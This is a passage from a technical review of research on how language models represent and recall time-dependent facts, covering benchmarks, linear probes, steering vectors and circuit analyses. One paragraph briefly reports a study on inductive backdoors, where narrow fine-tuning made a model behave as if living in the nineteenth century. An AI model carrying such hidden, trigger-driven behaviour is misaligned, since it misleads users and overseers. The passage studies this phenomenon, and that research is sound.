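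In TimeStress, by contrast, instruction-tuned models mostly did better, and the tuned version of the same Gemma model had more perfect records than any other model. The conflict probably comes more from how the two studies measure knowledge than from what tuning does to stored dates. TimeShift scores the probability of an entire sentence, including the date in front of it, and tuning changes the probability a model assigns to ordinary news prose. TimeStress scores only the answer to a question, a format that tuned models have been trained on.

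Rewording the headline also reduced accuracy, but it is unclear by how much. The paper reports that Gemma 2 27B chose the right year for 39% of paraphrases of events it had dated correctly. That description doesn't quite fit the table, where some models score 0.02% for exact days, which is too small to be a share of the handful of events they had dated to the day. If 39% is instead a share of all paraphrases, about 71% of Gemma's correct years stayed correct after rewording, a much smaller effect than the paper's description implies.

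In TimeShift's tests, Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters trained largely on synthetic text, scored 34% on years, barely above the 33% of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Synthetic exercises may teach reasoning well but contain few reports of when events happened. Recall of dates seems to depend on how much real, dated text a model has seen, which fits the argument that the year is worth learning only where the text supplies it.

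### Ordering events the model can date

In most of these tests, a model that answers wrongly may never have learned the fact. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) rule this out in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, whose results date from November 2025. Before asking a model to put events in order, they ask it separately for the year of each one and keep only the events for which it gives exactly the right year.

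GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, always put two twentieth-century events in the right order. It ordered the whole list correctly in 45% of trials with five events, 10% with ten, and none with twenty or more, even though it had just given the correct year for every event on these lists.

As with TimeStress, a strict measure understates how well the model did. Kendall's τ measures how well two orderings agree, and the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. For lists of twenty events, τ was 0.87, so about 94% of pairs were in the right order. A list of twenty has 190 pairs, so the model got about twelve wrong, and these were local mistakes in a broadly correct order.

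Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman then used US presidents, leaving out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive. GPT-4.1 ordered ten random presidents correctly in 36% of trials, but never ordered thirty correctly. When given all 43, it ordered them essentially perfectly, but in 95% of trials it added names that weren't on the list. The added names were always presidents, so they must have been Cleveland and Trump. The model appears to have reproduced a memorised sequence instead of sorting the names in the prompt. Such a sequence is a form of temporal knowledge, but it is different from having a date attached to each name.

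Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ordered lists of every length perfectly when it reasoned before answering (its "extended thinking" mode), as did OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium and high reasoning effort. Claude without extended thinking and GPT-5 at minimal effort failed on long lists much as GPT-4.1 did.

Only the effort setting changed between the GPT-5 runs. The model had already given the right years, so its failures at minimal effort came from using stored facts poorly, and more computation fixed that. However, this success doesn't show that the model has an internal timeline. In an excerpt of Claude's reasoning, the model writes out the presidents' terms of office and then checks which names are on the list. Once the dates are in the text, the model only has to reason over supplied dates, which even small models do well.

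### Stronger models, with and without search

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models on EvolveBench, and GPT-4o had the highest average score, 79%. It answered 72% of questions about a single past date correctly, and 76% when the question gave the start and end of the period. It did nearly as well when an event replaced the date, as in "when George W. Bush held the position of U.S. president" (75%, against 80% for the matching questions with explicit dates). The same change lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 48% to 28%. GPT-4o could evidently work out the time from the event, which requires more than associating the digits of a year with an answer.

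GPT-4o struggled with questions about elapsed time. Given an office-holder on one date and a number of days, it named the later office-holder in only 45% of cases. When Zhu and colleagues expressed the gap in years, the score rose to 60%. Converting days into years requires no knowledge of who held office, so a large part of the original failure was arithmetic.

Supplying documents didn't reliably help either. When the researchers gave GPT-4o passages retrieved from Wikipedia, its score on past dates fell from 72% to 64%. The search often returned irrelevant paragraphs because few passages mention the particular day in a question. The retrieval system was simple, and a model that can run its own searches and check the results might do much better.

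The best of these models no longer show some older failures. When asked who would hold an office in 2050, Llama 3 8B declined to answer 2% of the time, while GPT-4o declined 99% of the time. GPT-4.1 failed on long lists of presidents, but reasoning models handled them easily. Presidents are among the best-documented sequences in English, though, so we can't infer from this how the same models would do on the careers of obscure footballers. All of these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the low scores shouldn't be taken as limits on current models.

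### What a wrong answer shows

Ammar Khodja and colleagues conclude that their results expose shortcomings in how models internally represent time. Their reading is natural, but a wrong answer could also have several other causes.

A model can know a fact and still answer wrongly because of how the question is presented. GPT-5's reasoning effort is one example, and EvolveBench contains another. Phi-4 answered 48% of questions about past dates correctly. When Zhu and colleagues placed a true but more recent paragraph before the same questions, such as a report of Donald Trump's 2024 victory before a question about the president in 2007, the score fell to 10%, and Phi-4 gave the answer from the paragraph 78% of the time. The stored facts were the same in both conditions, so the wrong answers can't show that the facts were missing. Llama 3.1 70B lost only 6 points in the same test, so models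 differ in how easily the surrounding text overrides stored facts.

Models also make errors because some facts are rare in their training text. In EvolveBench, the models averaged 80% on heads of state, 56% on companies, 43% on athletes and 26% on organisations. The questions had the same format, so the most plausible difference is how often the training text mentions the facts and their dates. Models also did better on more popular facts in TimeStress, even though every fact there was fairly well known. A model that has never learned who ran a small organisation in 2014 will fail the question however well it represents time.

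Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that Wikidata's dates for athletes were often inaccurate, particularly when a footballer was on loan, and replaced them with career records from a sports website. TempLAMA and TimeStress also take their dates from Wikidata, and TimeStress includes sports teams. TimeStress reports a manual check of 50 generated questions that found one faulty, but the check covered the wording, not the dates. An error of a year or two would hardly affect a win rate, but it could easily keep a perfectly informed model from a perfect record, because a single date on the wrong side of the boundary is enough.

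None of these explanations covers everything. Errors in Wikidata are rarely large enough to account for dates that are off by three times a fact's duration, and rarity can't explain mistakes on facts where the model wins 95% of its comparisons. Models may represent only roughly when many facts held. With a loose association between Barack Obama and the early twenty-first century, a model would win most comparisons against dates in the 1950s or the 1800s. Its probabilities would fall gradually on either side of his presidency, with no clear start or end. Such an association could produce win rates of 78 to 87%, but so could an accurate interval that the model uses unreliably.

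## Whether hidden states encode the dates of people, events and eras

Researchers can also look for dates in a model's hidden states without asking it a question. Gurnee and Tegmark did this in 2023 by giving models only names and headlines and trying to recover a date for each one from the hidden states. The claim that language models represent time comes mainly from their results.

| Input | Number | Date to recover | Fit (*R*²) for Llama 2 7B / 13B / 70B |
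|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.79 / 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release, 1950 to 2020 | 0.79 / 0.81 / 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication, 2010 to 2020 | 0.56 / 0.65 / 0.75 |

They used linear probes, fitted by ridge regression. The hidden state at the last token of each name becomes one row of a matrix *A*, and the correct dates go into *Y*. The probe's weights are then

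*Ŵ* = argmin ‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖² = (*A*ᵀ*A* + *λI*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*

The first term penalises wrong dates. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. The probe dates a new name by multiplying the name's hidden state by *Ŵ*. *R*² measures the fit on names left out of training. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average date, and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

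The fit improved through the first half of the layers, then levelled off. It also improved with model size. Llama 2 did much better than Pythia, a family of smaller open models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama 2 was trained on about seven times as much text. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly helped. For the 70B model, the fit on historical figures rose only from 0.835 to 0.839. Asking for the date in the prompt also made little difference, so the model seems to compute the date whenever it processes the name.

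### One date per name

A probe that predicts a person's year of death from their name does not show whether the model represents when other facts about that person held. Winston Churchill, who died in 1965, was Chancellor of the Exchequer from 1924 to 1929 and prime minister from 1940 to 1945 and again from 1951 to 1955. A probe that reads 1965 from "Winston Churchill" gives only one number per name, so it could not recover the start and end dates of these three terms even if the model stored them all.

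A rough date for a person would still help a model answer some dated questions. If a model places Churchill in the first half of the twentieth century, it can reject 1850 and 1990 as years when he held office, but it can't work out from that alone which office he held in 1926. Such loose associations may explain the high win rates in TimeStress.

### Whether the probe supplies the order

A successful probe might itself have learned the order of the dates from its labels. Suppose the hidden states only mark which century a person belongs to, with a separate feature *z*(*c*) that is 1 for people from century *c* and 0 for everyone else. The model need not represent which century came first. A linear probe could still compute

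predicted year = Σ *m*(*c*) *z*(*c*)

where *m*(*c*) is the average year of death in century *c*. Its predictions would be good, but the timeline would come from the researchers' labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection themselves. To test it, they trained probes without any figures from one century, then used them to date the figures from that century. They did the same with decades for works and years for headlines. Training without anyone from the eighteenth century gives a probe no data for setting the weight on that century's feature. They scored each prediction by the share of items whose predicted dates fell closer to the true date than that prediction did, so 0.5 is chance and lower is better. For the 70B model, leaving out the period raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for works and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines.

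Leaving out a whole type of work, such as films, raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271. The predictions still ranked the works well, so the problem was mostly that the predicted dates were shifted.

Gurnee and Tegmark call the test with missing periods weak evidence, because a model could have overlapping features that don't follow decade boundaries. Another reason for caution is that people write about the eighteenth century in much the same terms as the seventeenth and nineteenth, so a probe may place an eighteenth-century name between names from those centuries even if the model has no timeline.

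Another control limits how much the probe can learn from its labels. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, use a few early and late texts to define an axis:

*d* = Σ (early text − late text)

The method then ranks other texts by how closely their vectors align with *d*. With no further training, this recovers a meaningful chronological order for speeches and news. The control uses axes built from texts assigned to the two groups at random, which should give no consistent order. The vectors come from commercial embedding models, which encode whole texts, so the method dates documents. A State of the Union address from 1990 can differ from one in 2015 simply because the presidents were discussing different topics.

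In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tests how far such differences in vocabulary could explain Gurnee and Tegmark's results. Static word embeddings, averaged over the words in a person's name, predict the year of death with an *R*² of 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.78 for Llama 2 7B's hidden states. A second kind of static vector, one for each Wikipedia article, does almost as well as Llama 2 on the people who have one (0.80 against 0.82). Neither method uses a transformer, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that a language model has built a timeline.

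The accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the data span nearly three thousand years and century alone accounts for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Llama 2 7B's median error is 95 years. Within a century, the correlation between predicted and true dates is only 0.12. A probe this coarse would be no use for separating Churchill's three spells in office, which all fall within 31 years.

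Sorting people within a century could reduce the regression's error by at most 0.4% of the variance, so the regression might not have learned to do it even if the hidden states contained the information. Barenholtz also removed from the hidden states everything that the century could linearly predict and trained a new probe on what was left. The correlation within centuries was still only 0.13.

The transformers did have an advantage when Barenholtz divided the figures into five long periods and left out one period at a time. Llama 2 7B's *R*² was 0.19 and a Pythia model's was 0.11, while all the static vectors in this test scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the average. Llama 2 therefore seems to contain a little information about order that these word vectors lack.

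Barenholtz did not test the works or the headlines, where the dates are much closer together. If the release dates were spread evenly over 1950 to 2020, an *R*² of 0.89 would mean a typical error of about seven years. The same calculation gives about a year and a half for the headlines. This is far more precise than the results for historical figures, although the wording may again explain much of it. For example, one headline in the collection, "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", can be dated to 2020 from its mention of social distancing.

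### Changing a represented date

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for neurons, the single units within an MLP layer, whose weights resemble the probe's direction. The activity of one such "time neuron" in Llama 2 7B correlates with the release dates of works at 0.77. When they gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", fixing the neuron's activity at different values changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. Unlike the probe, the neuron was not fitted to date labels, so its connection with dates must come from the model's own training.

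The ablation results make the neurons' role less clear. Gurnee and Tegmark set a time neuron to zero and listed the ten passages where the model's next-token prediction worsened most. For the neuron just described, only two of the ten involved predicting part of a year. For another time neuron, none did, and nine involved the title of a song or album, mostly from the early 1990s. That neuron could be helping the model recall pop music from a certain period, so it could correlate with dates without representing them.

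A second study, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), changes what models say about people's birth years. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B questions such as when the philosopher Karl Popper was born. They then looked for a few directions in the hidden state at the person's name that best predicted the model's answer, right or wrong. Seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional space predicted birth years with an *R*² of 0.91. The same method found nothing useful when they shuffled the years among the people, which rules out a probe so flexible that it would fit any labels.

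Moving the hidden state along these directions changed the answer. Llama 2 correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902, but increasingly strong edits along the first direction changed it to 1929, 1932 and then 1941. Edits in the opposite direction gave 1887 and 1882, but after that the years stopped falling steadily, with 1619 coming before 1888 and 1815. An edit along one of the other directions produced 2012, eighteen years after Popper died.

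These edits are stronger evidence than a probe alone, but the researchers chose the directions by fitting data, so the edits could act through a pathway the model does not normally use. Llama 2's exact answer for Popper also shows that a model can retrieve a precise date even if a probe trained across many centuries reads only a rough one. The same could be true of the dates when someone held office, but this example does not test that, because a birth year is again a single fixed date.

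### The shape of represented time

If models do place years in order, the order needn't take the form of a straight line. The curve that Karkada and colleagues derive for the years in word vectors is made of waves. The *n*th component of a year's vector rises and falls as the years pass, with frequency *k*(*n*) and amplitude

*a*(*n*) = √(2*σ* / (1 + *σ*² *k*(*n*)²))

where *σ* measures how slowly two years' tendency to appear together fades as the gap between them grows. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes. A linear probe can add the waves together to approximate a straight line, much as a Fourier series does. The slow waves give a rough date and the faster ones refine it, so the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*r* when the probe uses *r* components.

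Karkada and colleagues found a similar curve in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B after prompts such as "In the year 1776". They also found that the curve in vectors trained on Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, about which people have written an unusual amount. In Gemma, which reads each digit as a separate token, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states. Part of what a probe finds in a prompt containing a year may therefore be how the year is written.

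Other researchers have asked whether models distinguish recent years more finely than distant ones. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, had twelve models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with several formulas for distance, including one that measures both years from a reference year *R*. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of *R*, the distance is

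*d*(*i*, *j*) = | log |*R* − *i*| − log |*R* − *j*| |

With *R* set to 2025, the years 2005 and 2015 are log(20/10) ≈ 0.69 apart, about fourteen times the distance between 1815 and 1825, which is log(210/200) ≈ 0.05. Human perception of many quantities is also roughly logarithmic, which psychologists call the Weber–Fechner law.

Li and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that larger models spontaneously adopt a reference year and follow this law. The formula fit best for six of the twelve models, and its highest *R*² was 0.63. It also fit best when GPT-4o rated the same figures presented as numbers rather than years. The researchers chose 2025 as the reference year. When they estimated it from the ratings instead, the clearer results ranged from 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. The fit to 2025 therefore doesn't measure which year a model treats as the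 present.

In the Qwen models, probes recovered the ordinary numerical distance between years best in early layers and distance from the reference year best in later ones. The same formula also best fit the vectors from two of three embedding models, which suggests that the pattern comes partly from the training text. People write much more about the differences between 2005 and 2015 than about those between 1815 and 1825.

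This fits poorly with Karkada and colleagues' account, in which only the gap between two years matters, so ten years should count the same in any century. The kinks in their results at the world wars show that the account is an approximation. It may be more accurate for the period they studied, 1700 to 2020, than for a range that includes five centuries of the future.

Facts also hold for some length of time, and there is some evidence that models represent durations. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, gave seven open models scenarios with time horizons ranging from one day to 500 years. They trained probes to separate short horizons from long ones, then projected the average hidden state for each of ten horizons onto the probes' direction. The projections were close to linear in the logarithm of the duration, with an average *R*² above 0.90 in every model. But these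 durations are planning horizons, and the prompt often states them. A model could represent "ten years" in this way without encoding that someone held an office for ten years.

### Eras and ways of writing

In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to move a model's answers into the past by adding a vector for a historical era to its hidden states. They divide English and Chinese into four eras each. The English eras are Old (450 to 1150), Middle (1150 to 1500), Early Modern (1500 to 1700) and Modern (1700 to the present).

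To compute an era's vector, they tell the model to answer as someone from that era and give it fifteen tasks, such as describing a spring morning or explaining how to treat a fever. They repeat the tasks with a modern persona and subtract one average hidden state from the other:

*v*(era) = average state in the era's persona − average state in the modern persona

Because the tasks are the same, the subtraction should cancel out their topics. A second version blends in vectors from genuine historical texts. An and colleagues then fit a smooth curve through the points for the four eras, so that they can choose positions in between. To steer the model, they change each hidden state *h* to

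*h* + *λ* ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

with *λ* between 0.05 and 0.15. The added vector is thus 5 to 15% as long as the state itself.

The future leakage rate is the share of entities in the answers, such as people and inventions, that date from after the target era. In a separate test, the researchers also try to remove writing style from the era vector. They collect sentences with the same meaning in the language of different eras, find the main directions in which the sentences' hidden states differ, and subtract those directions from the vector.

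| Model | Leakage with simple vectors | Leakage with the blended curve | Separate test: blended curve, before and after removing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 34% | 26% | 19% → 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 37% | 36% | 38% → 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 19% | 42% | 19% → 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 26% | 45% | 28% → 36% |

An and colleagues interpret their results as showing that models represent history as a continuous curve. The table gives this only limited support. The blended curve clearly reduced leakage in one model, made little difference in another and increased it in the other two. A smooth curve can also pass through any four points, so fitting one doesn't show that positions between those points correspond to intermediate dates.

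The leakage rates may be too low. Every entity either dates from after the era or doesn't, so the leakage rate and the share of entities that suit the era should add up to 100%. For the base Qwen model with simple vectors, they add up to only 70%. Most likely, some answers named nothing that could be dated and so scored zero on both measures. Excluding those answers would raise the leakage rate to nearly 50%.

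The vectors also probably don't separate what people knew in an era from how they wrote. Removing style raised leakage in two of the four models, and An and colleagues say that knowledge and style remain entangled, especially for the oldest era. Where leakage stayed low, some style may have survived, because the method removes only the main linear directions. When the researchers added the Old English vector while the model was answering a Chinese prompt, the model wrote in Old English, so the vector evidently encodes the language as well as the date. A model that was only imitating Old English would also seldom mention telephones, because texts in that language don't.

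A better test would compare periods with nearly the same language but different facts, such as 1990 and 2010. The Time Travel Engine can't make this comparison because its shortest English era lasts two hundred years, and its Modern era includes both George Washington and Cristiano Ronaldo.

Modern language can also carry a strong signal of period. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century in conversations unrelated to birds, for example by describing the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The names and inventions of a period must be linked closely enough in the model that training on one changes how it talks about the other. This behaviour could come from a single internal setting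 for the era or from many separate associations that shift together, and neither would require the model to distinguish 1926 from 1941.

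## How a year in the prompt selects the fact that held then

To complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" correctly, a model must use the year to choose among his clubs. Probes that recover one date per name can't show how it does this. Since 2025, several groups have instead traced how the year affects the answer by finding the parts of the network that matter for dated facts and interfering with them.

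### Temporal heads

Park and colleagues looked for attention heads that models use for dated facts but not for permanent ones. They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5 7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B). They treated each model as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one node to another that uses its output. A circuit is a small part of this graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task.

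To find the parts that depend on time, they contrasted prompts for different years with different correct answers. The score of an edge *e* for year *T* is

*S*(*e*, *T*) = log *p*(answer for *T*) − log *p*(answer for *T*, with *e* removed)

The edge stays in the circuit if its score exceeds 0.1. The search also uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of the model.

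Park and colleagues extracted circuits for facts about athletes' clubs, presidents, chief executives and defence budgets in 1999, 2004 and 2009. For comparison, they also extracted circuits for permanent facts, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh. Most MLP layers appeared in both kinds of circuit. A few attention heads, which they call temporal heads, appeared in almost every dated circuit but in none of the circuits for permanent facts. The attention patterns of these heads link the subject's name to the year.

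The circuits only partly reproduce the full model's performance. Park and colleagues score each circuit from 0 to 100. A circuit that does at least as well as the full model scores 100, and the score falls exponentially with the shortfall. Llama 2's dated circuits averaged 55. A single circuit with that score would keep only about 40% of the full model's preference for the right answer.

The heads were tested directly by setting their outputs to zero. For dated and permanent facts, the table gives the average probability of the right answer among a set of candidate answers. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz, scored by word overlap with the correct answer.

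| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts | Permanent facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Layer 15 head 0, layer 18 head 3 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Layer 17 head 15 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Layer 10 head 13 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage is fairly specific to dated facts, but it varies widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Phi-3's drop comes almost entirely from defence budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Across its other six categories, the average fell only from 29.1% to 28.4%. Phi-3's circuits for defence budgets also had only two or three nodes and a single edge, and Park and colleagues had to lower the threshold to get even those.

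In Llama 2, the largest drop was for each year's highest-grossing film (23.1% to 9.4%), while the figure for presidents fell from 80.7% to 75.6%. For athletes' clubs, the category that includes Ronaldo, removing the heads made very little difference in any model, with changes ranging from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.4. Temporal heads therefore contribute to recalling dated facts, but the models keep most of that ability without them.

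The heads do more than detect numbers, since they were absent from the circuits for Roman numerals and the number of sides of a shape. They also appeared when a prompt identified the year by the Athens Olympics or a Champions League final in Barcelona. Their scores were lower in these cases, sometimes below the usual threshold. The circuits for presidents also reproduced the model's behaviour less well, with a score of about 40.

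Park and colleagues also used the heads to edit answers. They ran prompts such as "In 2009, the name of president of South Korea was" and recorded the head's value vector at the year, the content the head passes to any token attending there. They averaged these vectors, multiplied the average by 1, 3 or 6, and added it at the year in a prompt the model had answered wrongly. Before the edit, Llama 2 named Vladimir Putin as Russia's president in 2009, and afterward it correctly named Dmitry Medvedev.

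When they tried this with every head in Llama 2, head 3 in layer 18 succeeded most often. Qwen's temporal head was also the best in its model, but editing Phi-3's had little effect. The successes suggest that the heads carry some information about the year that works for more than one subject. However, the edits added as much as six times a normal value, so they are better evidence of what the heads can do than of what they usually do.

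### Features for years and periods

Park and colleagues' method treats each MLP layer as a single node, so it can't show whether part of a layer specialises in time. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) examines the inside of layers in three smaller models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. It uses transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output. A transcoder has many more units than the layer, but only a few are active at once. These units, called features, are usually easier to interpret than the layer's own neurons.

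The researchers found 31 features in layers 4 to 7 that were active at the year token for every year from 2020 to 2024, and about 40 features for each individual year. Some of these respond to the people and events of a period as well as to its date, such as one in layer 7 that responds to language about the coronavirus pandemic. Several features in layer 14 cover overlapping stretches of the years 2015 to 2024.

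Govindan and colleagues then forced the 31 shared features to strongly negative values, a stronger intervention than setting them to zero. On questions that named a year, Gemma's score for overlap with the expected answer fell from at least 0.90 to between 0.30 and 0.49. Doing the same to 31 random features reduced the score only to between 0.74 and 0.83. The effect was less specific in Qwen3 4B, where the intervention also cut the score on school mathematics problems from 0.52 to 0.31.

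Adding a year was harder than removing one. When a question asked who had "recently" won something, amplifying the features for 2020 raised the score for the 2020 answer from 0.07 to about 0.2, whereas stating the year in the question gave 0.35. Govindan and colleagues suggest that the word "recently" was still shifting the model towards a different time, and that they had amplified the features at too many tokens.

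They also ran Park and colleagues' method on Gemma 2 2B. It found temporal heads in layers 0, 2 and 7 but missed the features in layer 14, so a list of temporal heads doesn't fully show where a model processes dates. The features, in turn, don't show how attention carries the year to the place where the model produces the answer.

### Following the year to the player's name

Niwa and colleagues trace that path. They call the task anchored factual recall: given an anchor, a subject and a relation, the model has to select the object that held at that time. They took facts from TempLAMA that a model answers correctly for at least two years with different answers, and tested four models:

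- Llama 3.1 8B
- Qwen2.5 7B
- Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on reasoning

Each prompt gives five completed examples about other subjects, relations and years, then ends with an incomplete sentence such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". It is paired with a prompt that is identical except that the year is 2020, so any difference between the two runs starts at the year. The model must answer both prompts correctly.

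They first used attention knockout to block chosen tokens from attending to "2010" in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking "Ronaldo" lowered the probability of Real Madrid mainly when applied in the early to middle layers. Blocking the last token, "for", had little effect in the early layers but lowered the probability from the middle layers onwards. Blocking "played" had much less effect. This order was the same in all four models.

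The year therefore influences the answer by two routes. In the subject-mediated route, the year changes the hidden state at "Ronaldo", which then influences the last token. In the direct route, the year influences the last token without going through "Ronaldo".

To see what the year changes at "Ronaldo", Niwa and colleagues copied the whole hidden state at the name's last token from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. The logit of Real Madrid rose and the logit of Juventus fell, most strongly in the middle layers. When the data included other answers for a subject, their logits barely changed. The copied state therefore raises the logit of the answer for its own year, rather than of everything associated with the subject.

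There is a simpler explanation that this result doesn't exclude. The year might add the same vector to every subject, a sort of "2010" label, and leave later layers to work out what it means for Ronaldo. Niwa and colleagues tested this by estimating the label from other subjects:

*τ* = average over other subjects of (state in 2010 − state in 2020)

They added *τ* to Ronaldo's 2020 state and compared the result with inserting the real 2010 state. In both cases they prevented every later token from drawing on the year, so it couldn't affect the answer by another path. The table uses the recovery score from earlier, where 1 means the patch restores the full preference of the 2010 run.

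| Model | Real state for the year | Generic year offset | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.08 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 25% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 26% |
| DeepSeek distilled Llama 8B | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0% |

The generic offset reproduces at most about a quarter of the effect. Most of the year's effect at "Ronaldo" must therefore depend on Ronaldo, which suggests that the model has already combined the year with information about him. However, the test only covers labels that work by simple addition. It could miss a label that has the same meaning for every subject but takes a different form for each.

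Park and colleagues had found limited evidence of this route in one example about Lionel Messi. When they corrupted parts of the prompt and then restored hidden states one region at a time, restoring the subject together with the year helped most, especially around layers 10 to 20. They suggested that the model treats a subject in a given year almost as a separate entity. Niwa and colleagues' result supports this idea across many facts and four models.

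The relation affects a later step. When Niwa and colleagues replaced "played for" with "was attending", the last token took information from "Ronaldo" through a noticeably different mix of heads. Changing the year altered this mix far less, in every layer of every model. The year mainly changes the state at the name, and the relation determines which heads extract information from it.

### From the year straight to the last token

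The direct route needs a different test, because copying the whole state of the last token would bring along information from both routes. Niwa and colleagues used value injection. The attention update at "for" is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so they could isolate the part that comes from the year. For each layer *ℓ* they computed

Δ*a*(*ℓ*) = contribution of "2010" − contribution of "2020"

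and added this difference at "for" in the 2020 run. The rest of the run starts unchanged, so the state at "Ronaldo" is still the one that favours Juventus.

The injection restored between 0.37 and 0.49 of the preference for the 2010 answer. When it was repeated with the outputs of all the MLP layers at "for" held at their values from the ordinary 2020 run, recovery fell to 0.01 or less. The signal that the last token receives from the year therefore has almost no effect on the choice of club until MLP layers transform it.

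Niwa and colleagues also measured how much each MLP layer's output directly favours one answer over the other. The difference between the two years was close to zero in the lower and middle layers and positive in a band of upper layers. By then, information about the player and the relation could also have reached the last token. The upper MLPs could therefore be combining the year, player and relation, although this experiment doesn't show how.

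### How the routes combine

The next experiment allowed only chosen tokens to draw on the year, at every layer. Let *G* be the resulting gain in the correct answer's logit over a competing answer, compared with a run in which no later token can draw on the year. Niwa and colleagues found that

*G*(subject only) + *G*(direct only) ≈ *G*(both)

The two sides differ by less than 5% in three models. In the DeepSeek model, the sum is 7% too small. Together, the two routes account for 69 to 90% of the year's total effect. The rest depends on other tokens, such as the relation and the punctuation.

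Both routes helped on 73 to 82% of the questions where at least one did, counting even tiny gains. When the minimum gain is set between 0.1 and 0.3, the share falls to between 42 and 66%.

Transformers can sometimes compensate for a missing part, which would make it hard to measure how much each route normally contributes. Niwa and colleagues checked for this by replacing the states at the subject with states that contained no information from the year. After they subtracted the effect of the replacement itself, the direct route's contribution changed by between −0.045 and 0.010, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero. So the direct route does not seem to contribute more when the subject route is weaker.

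The subject route's share of the two routes' combined gain depends on the kind of fact. It is 64 to 75% for the offices that politicians hold and about 50% for employers. For sports teams it is only 20 to 46%, so the answer for Ronaldo's club probably depends more on the direct route. For the owners of companies it is 14 to 34% in the three models with enough cases.

The earlier interventions show the same difference between offices and teams. Patching the subject's state raised the correct answer's logit by 59 to 77% of the full difference for offices, compared with 29 to 50% for teams. With value injection, recovery through the MLPs was higher for teams (0.43 to 0.68) than for offices (0.16 to 0.23).

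The models also broadly agree about which facts rely more on which route, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two of the four models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which makes this agreement a little less impressive. Still, it suggests that the balance between routes reflects something about the facts or how people write about them. The relation is part of the explanation, but Niwa and colleagues don't know what else is.

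### Why removing "time-sensitive" heads changes so little

One of Niwa and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the existence of temporal heads. They measured each head's attention from the last token to the subject's last token. They classed heads as relation-sensitive if this attention changed more with the relation than with the year, and as time-sensitive if it changed more with the year. They then selected about a tenth of all heads and removed what those heads carry between the two tokens.

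| Heads | Prompts where the top prediction changed |
|---|---|
| Relation-sensitive | 52 to 67% |
| Random, with similar contributions | 8 to 12% |
| Time-sensitive | 2 to 5% |

It would be easy to conclude that heads concerned with time hardly matter. But this intervention removes much less of a head than Park and colleagues' ablation does. The part of a head's output that comes from the subject is

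contribution = *α* *W* *v*

where *α* is the attention weight on the subject, *v* is the value vector computed from the subject's hidden state and *W* is the head's output matrix. Niwa and colleagues subtract only this term, and only at the last token. The head can still take information directly from the year, and it can still carry the year to "Ronaldo". Park and colleagues set the head's whole output to zero at every position. Since their temporal heads link the subject to the year, moving the year into the subject's state may be exactly what those heads do.

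The two studies also select heads differently. Niwa and colleagues select them by changes in *α*, but the year can change *v* while *α* stays the same. Suppose a head gives "Ronaldo" an attention weight of 0.3 in both runs, but *v* promotes Real Madrid in the 2010 run and Juventus in the 2020 run. The head passes on the full effect of the year, yet it shows no sensitivity to time on this measure. If its attention changes when the question is about Ronaldo's school, it will count as relation-sensitive.

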